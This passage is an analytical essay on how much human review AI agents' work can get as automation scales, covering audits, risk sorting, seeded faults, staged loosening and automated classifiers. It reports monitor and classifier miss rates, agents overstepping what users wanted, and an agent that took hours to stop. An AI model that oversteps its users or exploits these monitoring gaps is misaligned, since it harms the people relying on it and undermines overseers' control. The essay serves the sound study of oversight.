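If agents do the equivalent of 1,000 hours of work and the verifiable share is 20%, production gains 200 hours. The other 800 hours add nothing to production, and any of that work that departs from what people wanted also uses up resources. Catalini and colleagues call this loss a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the work looks useful until the damage appears. One of their examples is an AI tutor that gives students the answers, which makes them more satisfied but means they learn less.

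If the drain grows large enough, the result is what they call a "Hollow Economy". Measured activity is high, but people get little benefit from it, and hidden faults build up until an unusual event makes many systems fail together. Firms may drift into this because each gains from skipping checks while other people bear much of the harm. In the model, a firm's spending on verification falls towards the minimum as its liability for failures approaches zero. It also falls as the agents become better aligned with human intentions, much as a self-interested reviewer looks less carefully when faults are rarer.

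In his newsletter *Import AI 447*, Jack Clark said he enjoyed the paper's ideas but wondered whether its formal sections were "theory slop", included more for show than to support the argument. In places, the equations support weaker claims than the prose makes. Catalini and colleagues write that verification strictly caps the value agents can create. But their production formula lets human judgment and verified labour partly substitute for each other (σ is one), so output keeps growing as long as the verifiable share holds steady. With equal weights on the two, a hundredfold increase in verified labour multiplies their combined contribution by ten. The formula gives a hard cap only if the verifiable share shrinks as fast as agent labour grows. That would happen if reviewers' hours were fixed and every task took the same time to check, as in step 3.

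A larger problem is the assumption that unverified work adds no valid output. In the equation for the drain, harm depends on misalignment, so perfectly aligned agents do no damage even if nobody checks their work. Yet the production equation still assigns that work zero value. A customer who receives a correct refund, for example, benefits even if nobody checked it first.

The assumption suits some work better than others. An audit is worth little unless somebody takes responsibility for it, and a buyer who can't tell good legal advice from bad may refuse to pay for either. But for most ordinary services, sound unchecked work should count. In the example with a verifiable share of 20%, suppose that each unit of valid labour adds one unit of value and each misaligned unit drains one. Under the original assumption, agents add more than they drain only if they are more than 75% aligned. Counting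 sound unchecked work lowers the threshold to 37.5%.

### When unchecked growth is worth having

An economy of rubber stamps could therefore be a rich one. If 99% of an AI's proposals are sound, approving all of them delivers many real refunds, repairs and medicines along with the mistakes. The growth is worth having as long as

value per decision > p × (1 − d) × loss

where p is the error rate, d is the catch rate and the loss is the average harm from a faulty decision that gets through. This is a serious objection to treating every lapse of oversight as a failure.

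The 100 reviewers from the earlier example show how strong the incentive to review quickly can be. If each decision is worth $20 on average, 1% of decisions are faulty, and each missed fault costs $500, the expected loss per decision is $0.72 with half-hour reviews and $4.85 with 20-second reviews. But the faster team approves 108,000 decisions a day instead of 1,200, so its daily net benefit is about $1.6 million, compared with $23,000 for the slower team. A company that insisted on half-hour reviews would give up nearly all the benefit to prevent losses it could easily afford to repay.

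Almost none of that benefit comes from the 20-second glance, which saves about 15 cents per decision compared with no review. The objection is therefore a good argument for unchecked automation of small, repairable decisions, but it doesn't support the claim that human approval is what makes them safe, so it doesn't refute step 6.

The comparison also changes if a missed fault costs more on average. At 20 seconds per review, the company breaks even when that cost is about $2,060. Above that, each extra decision loses money on average, so working faster increases the total loss.

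### Rare, very large losses

The average can be misleading when a few losses are enormous. A common way to describe such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

(m ÷ x)^a

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and a sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. The average loss is a·m ÷ (a − 1) if a is greater than one. With m at $100 and a at 1.25, the average is $500, as in the example. Lowering a to 1.05 raises the median loss only from $174 to $194, but it raises the average to $2,100, which is above the break-even point. If a is one or less, the average has no finite value, and the expected loss depends on how bad the worst case can be.

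Experience would give little warning. When a is 1.05, about one fault in a thousand causes a loss above about $72,000, and all the smaller losses together contribute only about $590 to the $2,100 average. A company that has missed a thousand faults could therefore accurately report average losses far below break-even and still be on course to do more harm than good.

Limited liability makes this worse. If the company can pay at most $72,000 before it goes bankrupt, its own average loss per missed fault is about $660. It will keep approving at full speed because doing so is profitable, even though the total cost to everyone exceeds the benefit.

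Even tiny probabilities matter when the possible loss is extreme. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, adds $100 to the expected cost of a decision worth $20. An economy making a billion such decisions a day would reach a trillion in less than three years. No one could measure a risk that small by studying past decisions, and a large enough disaster may leave nobody able to repair the damage.

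There is some reason to expect losses in an automated economy to have heavy tails. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but speed up its risks, because damage to one link can be very costly. His examples are attacks on the financial system and the misuse of a virology lab. In the two-task formula above, with both tasks at 100, cutting either one by 90% reduces output by 82%. Copies of one AI model can also make the same mistake in many places at once, so many small losses can occur together.

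Catalini and colleagues therefore err in both directions. They undervalue sound unchecked work, and they count a misaligned unit of labour as draining only one unit of resources, although a single bad decision could destroy far more than the labour that went into it.

Benefits can also be very uneven, and people die when approval of a great medicine is slow. The value per decision should include such benefits, which can justify taking some risk. But a delay usually postpones a benefit, while a permanent disaster also removes the benefits that would have come later. The $20 calculation therefore can't guide decisions that could cause such a disaster.

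### What growth forecasts leave out

The trade-off can also distort productivity figures. Suppose a task takes a person an hour by hand, but an AI can do it and the person only has to check the result. A worker who glances at each result for three minutes finishes 20 times as many tasks as before, while one who spends 30 minutes on a proper review finishes only twice as many. A study that times the first worker will find a 20-fold gain, and a forecaster who applies that figure to an economy with proper review will overstate the gain by a factor of ten.

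At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of code changes tripled, but by the end about a third of them received no human review. The extra output was real, but a forecast based on it can't also assume that people checked every change.

Software may also be an unusually favourable case. Catalini says in Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives* that software has the fastest feedback and the most automatic tests, which is why rapid automation appears there first. A bad code change may fail a test within minutes, but it can take years to discover a bad investment or a wrong diagnosis. Light review that works for code may allow much more harm in finance or medicine, so the productivity gains are harder to reproduce in those fields.

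Forecasters can avoid the inconsistency by stating how long people spent reviewing the work behind their productivity figures. A developer who cites human approval as a safeguard should report what share of serious faults reviewers catch in that same amount of time. If the safety case is based on 30-minute reviews and the growth forecast on 20-second reviews, the forecast output is 90 times what the reviewers in the safety case could approve.

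## Whether real oversight can be made cheaper

Evidence from half-hour reviews can't justify 20-second ones, but a company may not need to spend half an hour on every decision. Researchers, regulators and AI developers have proposed several ways to use less human time without making every review cursory, though most of them don't guarantee that a person looks at every decision.

### Sorting by risk

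The 100 reviewers in the earlier example have 36,000 minutes a day between them. If 108,000 decisions arrive, each gets 20 seconds, and on the illustrative curve the team catches about 3% of the 1,080 faulty ones. Suppose instead that a program ranks the decisions by risk, sends the riskiest 1% to the team and lets the rest go ahead. Spending half an hour on each of those 1,080 decisions takes 32,400 minutes, which fits the budget. The team then catches

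share of all faults that the program sends × catch rate of a half-hour review

If the program sends the team 80% of the faults, the team catches 0.80 × 0.86, or about 68% of all faults. The number of faults let through falls from 1,048 to about 340.

Even a much worse sorter would be useful. Half-hour reviews of the 1% it ranks riskiest catch more faults than a glance at everything once that 1% contains about 3.5% of the faults, three and a half times as many as a random 1% would contain.

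An 80% share is demanding when 1% of decisions are faulty, because 864 of the 1,080 decisions sent to the team would then be faulty. The company could reject all 1,080 unread, which would stop more faults than the reviewers do and wrongly reject only 216 sound decisions. Reviewers add more when faults are rarer, because they have to pick out the few faulty decisions from many sound ones. If one decision in 1,000 were faulty, the same sorter would send the team about 86 faulty decisions and nearly 1,000 sound ones.

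But nobody reviews the other 106,920 decisions, so any fault among them goes through. The gain in throughput is also a fixed multiple. If volume rises tenfold and review hours don't, the team can read only the riskiest 0.1% of decisions. To catch the same share of faults, the sorter then has to place them in the top 0.1% instead of the top 1%.

### Sweden's mammography trial

Breast screening provides the best field test of sorting cases by risk. In the Swedish programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to screening in which an AI model scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

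*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They are the closest thing to a count of missed cancers.

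| | With AI sorting | Two radiologists for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening (d) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women wrongly recalled (f) | 1.5% | 1.5% |

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, sorting cut radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%, so the same staff could screen about 79% more women. The catch rate also rose.

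The result for interval cancers is less certain than the table suggests. The trial aimed to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher than without it. The plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI group narrowly passed. The trial also did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused illness) or deaths from breast cancer. Overdiagnosis would raise the measured catch rate without helping anyone, although the improvement was in invasive cancers, not the earliest, non-invasive kind.

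At least one radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial, so this kind of sorting can at most halve the number of readings. MASAI is therefore good evidence for giving low-risk cases less attention, but little evidence for leaving 99% of them unreviewed. It also can't separate the benefit of sorting from that of the marks on the images.

A sorter may do worst on the cases where people most need help. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an older and a newer version of one commercial model on past mammograms. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the older version scored 45.0% and the newer one 44.5%. Some of those cancers had probably not been visible yet, so no sorter could have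 flagged them all. But the upgrade improved the model only on cancers that radiologists were already finding. If the company's program sent 45% of the faults to the 100 reviewers instead of 80%, the reviewers would catch about 38% of all faults.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much review a system will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the final results 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of the cases from one system and 29.6% from the other. The most likely explanation is that the system that needed less review gave better signals about which of its answers were doubtful.

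### Auditing a random sample

A sorter is built to catch the risks its designers anticipated. A random audit can also catch other risks, because every decision has the same chance of being selected. Auditors usually review decisions after they have taken effect, so the audit doesn't delay them.

Suppose auditors check 1% of decisions and catch 90% of the faults they see. Any single faulty decision then has a 0.9% chance of discovery. If the same fault occurs k times, the chance of finding it at least once is

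1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.9)ᵏ

| Times the fault occurs | Chance that the audit finds it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 500 | 99% |

The audit is therefore very good at finding a flaw that makes an AI miscalculate the same kind of refund all day. On average, such a fault will have occurred about 111 times before an auditor catches it, which is tolerable if the company can trace the other errors and pay people back. The audit is nearly useless against a single catastrophe, which an auditor would discover only after it had happened, if at all.

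Auditing has a large advantage in a growing economy, because the sample doesn't have to grow with the number of decisions. Suppose a fault affects 500 of 108,000 daily decisions, or about one in 216. If volume rose a hundredfold and auditors still checked only 1,080 decisions a day, they would have the same 99% chance of finding the fault that day. But the harm before discovery would grow with volume, because the fault would have affected 50,000 people by then instead of 500.

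An audit can also test the reviewers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed with the machine, and asking reviewers for reasons whether they agree or disagree. When only an override requires a report, reviewers can save work by agreeing. Asking for reasons either way would remove that incentive, but it would also add writing time to every approval, and reviewers could easily have an AI draft the reasons.

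*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep records for random samples of AI-generated work. For each item, they would note whether a person reviewed it, what defects it had, how severe they were, and whether someone found them during review, before release or after release. Dividing the number of defects found during review by the total found so far would give an estimate of the share that reviewers catch. This estimate would probably be too high, because some of the defects they missed would not have been found yet.

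### Planting known faults

Airports have used seeded errors for years. Their system, called threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. When screeners see a threat, they press a button and learn at once whether it was a projection. If it was, they inspect the bag again with the projection removed.

Projection gives a usable measure of how well screeners detect threats. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Screeners who found more projections also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. About 100 projections per screener were enough for a moderately reliable score, provided the images were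 not too easy.

Laboratory experiments offer more direct evidence on whether planting faults makes people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched screens of letters for rare targets. The researchers then mixed 50 extra searches, each with a target, into 150 ordinary ones and showed the students afterwards where the target had been. In one experiment, detection in the ordinary searches rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms.

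The improvement did not extend to other kinds of target. When the students were looking for both a T and an O and the extra searches contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested this was because planted targets led people to look first at things that resembled them, but not to inspect more of the screen.

Projected images can also be unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate projected images from their own airport. About a third showed a visible artefact or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners at that airport found 88% of projections, but their detection rate for real, carefully hidden weapons could be much lower.

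Planted faults also use up the time the company wanted to save. A quarter of the searches in the letter experiment were extra. If a quarter of the half-hour reviewers' cases were plants, the reviewers would make 900 real decisions a day instead of 1,200. In two of the experiments, students also took about 6% and 8% longer to decide that nothing was there.

The airport planted threats in only 2.9% of bags, a rate that would take up about 35 of the team's decisions a day. At that rate, someone who reviews 12 cases a day would need about 290 working days to see 100 planted cases, while a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each case would need just over three. Where each case gets careful attention, planted cases therefore take more reviewer time and a reliable score takes longer to produce.

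In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) want AI companies to test their own staff by planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden weakness, throughout their AI agents' work. Companies would report what share of the flaws got past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. They would also plant flawed proposals among the decisions reserved for senior staff. Pistillo and colleagues note that American regulators already require clinical laboratories to process samples whose known results are withheld from them. They found no published test of this kind for the people who review flagged activity at AI companies, and they warn that such tests probably overstate real performance, since people behave differently when they suspect a test.

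### Approving plans and rules

Another way to save time is to ask for approval less often and make each approval cover more. A user who spends five minutes on a 16-step plan spends only about 19 seconds per step, but can see how the steps fit together and whether they serve the original purpose. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, which at least shows that they engage with the plans.

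A standing rule reduces review time further. Half an hour spent on a rule that covers 10,000 refunds comes to less than a fifth of a second per refund. But the reviewer must judge cases that haven't arisen yet, and a mistake in the rule affects every refund it covers. Random audits find this kind of repeated fault quickly, so they work well alongside standing rules.

After a user approves a plan, the agent may learn something that makes the next step a bad idea, or it may depart from the plan. The user then has to notice by watching or by checking the result, and audits don't easily fix this weakness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no error message, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of what could have gone wrong.

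Many experienced users let the agent run and interrupt it when they see a problem. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

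Anthropic concluded in February that experienced users were actively monitoring the agent. It advised governments not to require human approval of every action, because this would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". The advice is reasonable given how few dangerous commands people refuse when they approve each one, though Anthropic sells agents and so has a commercial interest in it.

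The data only partly support the claim about monitoring. Users who no longer approve each action have more occasion to interrupt, and experienced users may take on harder tasks. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't measure how often the agent did something harmful while the user wasn't watching. The longest turns lasted more than 45 minutes, longer than it took Mackworth's volunteers to lose much of their accuracy.

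However much practice users have, they also have to interrupt before the harm is done. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which stopping an agent took a long time even though the monitoring worked. An automatic monitor flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI ended the run two and a half hours after that.

An agent can reduce the need for supervision by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than people interrupted it. These questions direct human attention to doubtful cases without requiring anyone to watch for them. But the agent has to recognise when it is uncertain, so this does little about confident mistakes.

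### Loosening review in stages

Regulators can also begin with full review and relax it as evidence accumulates. Suppose a regulator lets a company's AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

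Reviewing a few hundred cases is enough to reveal common faults. If a physician who misses nothing finds no fault in the first 100 cases, the error rate is probably below 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 clean cases, the limit falls to 0.6%. If the physician catches only half the faults, both limits double. If the physician approves everything without checking, a clean record gives no information about the error rate. A regulator could plant a few bad prescriptions early on to test how reliably the physician catches faults.

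Rare faults will mostly stay hidden. A mistake that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing among the first 500. That is a sensible risk for acne creams, since a bad reaction is usually mild and the patient can stop using them, but the same schedule would be reckless for a drug that could kill one patient in 10,000. The early record also becomes less informative if the company changes its model or starts to accept patients with more complicated histories, so it should be possible to return to an earlier stage.

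### Letting a machine review first

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most human approvals with a classifier, which did far better than people in Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers. Its first stage quickly blocks anything that looks doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first blocked. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't sway it with a persuasive justification as it might sway a person.

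Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (f) | Overstepping actions missed (1 − d) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless blocks but more than doubles the misses. Designers of automatic review therefore face a trade-off like that of human reviewers, except that they accept more missed faults to reduce interruptions rather than to save time. The test included only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to.

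Automated approval greatly reduces interruptions. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's product site, reports that Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, says its own classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of chats that use it interrupt the user at least once. These figures measure convenience, since none of them counts the harmful actions that got through.

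At a large enough scale, people directly review almost none of what AI agents do. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that people review about 50 of them after other AI systems have filtered and summarised the flags. The monitors flag only one or two in every thousand records, so people read between one in a million and one in two million. Spending ten minutes on each flag would take more than 400 full-time reviewers. If one incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewing them all at the present rate would take almost two years, though Anthropic could presumably speed up in an emergency.

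Reliable automatic review would ease the shortage of human verification that is central to Catalini, Hui and Wu's model. The main objection is that a checker may share blind spots with the system it checks, particularly if both come from the same developer and learned from similar data. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. But if half of each checker's misses are faults that neither can detect, and the rest are independent, about 5.3% get past both, and adding more checkers of the same kind can't reduce this below 5%.

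Some evidence suggests that different models miss different errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to find them. The errors that different language models caught were "surprisingly uncorrelated", so pooling their answers worked well. This is encouraging for a company that checks one developer's agent with another developer's model. It is weaker evidence about faults that a model produces itself, because the researchers inserted these errors on purpose. They also did not count false alarms. A human reviewer does not guarantee independence either, as Anthropic's testers showed.

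### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics and some software, an AI can supply a proof along with its answer, written so that a simple program can check every step. The checker applies fixed rules rather than estimating whether the work looks right, so it doesn't share the model's blind spots, and nobody needs to trust the model.

Machine verification can save a great deal of reading. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The agents produced 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text, which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Nobody had to read them to trust the result, because a machine had verified it.

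People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. A proof that a payment program never pays the same invoice twice doesn't show that the invoice is legitimate. Like a standing rule, a formal statement can cover any number of decisions, so it deserves a long review. An error in it affects everything that depends on it. If an AI also translated the requirement into formal language, the blind-spot problem can return in the translation.

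Most decisions have no such statement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that programs can check much of what a software agent produces, but that checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner and that there is no correct answer to compare a long-term plan with. A proof could show that a loan program applied the bank's rules correctly, but not that the rules were wise or that the applicant told the truth.

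### Which remedies leave room for growth

The argument that growth and safety are incompatible rests on four premises: a person approves every consequential output, review hours grow slowly, each review takes a fixed time, and safety depends on those reviews. None of the remedies adds human hours, but most relax one of the other three premises. The table ranks the remedies by how far output could grow before human time limited it again.

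| Remedy | Premise it relaxes | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checkable proof | A person must approve each output, and safety depends on that person | Few requirements have a precise formal statement |
| Automated first review | The same two | Faults that the checker can't detect |
| Random audit | A person must approve each output | It finds repeated faults, and only after they occur |
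| Staged loosening | A person must approve each output, once a record exists | Rare faults don't show up in the record |
| Plans and rules | Each output needs its own review time | A mistake affects everything the approval covers |
| Sorting by risk | A person must approve each output | The sorter's blind spots, and a fixed multiple of growth |
| Seeded errors | None, though they make reviewers more dependable | They use up review time |

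Someone who cared only about keeping people involved would nearly reverse this order. Seeded errors keep a person in every loop and make that person better at the job, while a machine-checked proof needs no one once the statement being proved is right.

For decisions that people can undo, the remedies near the top of the table are often good enough. A company that audits its refunds doesn't need someone to approve each one, because it can find a flaw later, correct it and repay the customers. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside a project without review for the same reason, since programmers can inspect the edits and restore the old version.

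Audits and interruptions come too late for a decision nobody can undo, so the safeguards have to work beforehand. That leaves proof where possible, automatic review with a very low miss rate, and people with enough time to look. Some users already divide their work this way. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who goes back to checking each action by hand when an agent touches production systems, and a manager at Garner Health who doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so their examples show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

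How much human time this would take depends on how many decisions are irreversible. In Anthropic's February data, about 0.8% of agents' actions seemed irreversible, based on Claude's own judgment of nearly a million single actions. About half of those actions were in software, and the share could be much higher in medicine or law. At that rate, 864 of the 108,000 daily decisions in the example would be irreversible, and the 100 reviewers could spend half an hour on each and have more than a quarter of their time left.

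The team would use up that spare time in about nine months if decisions increased by 58% a year, review hours increased by 1% a year, and the irreversible share stayed at 0.8%. To keep careful human review of irreversible decisions, an economy growing that fast would have to make more of its actions reversible, for instance by holding deleted files for a month or delaying large payments by a day. Where that is impossible, the number of irreversible decisions could grow only about as fast as the time people have to review them.
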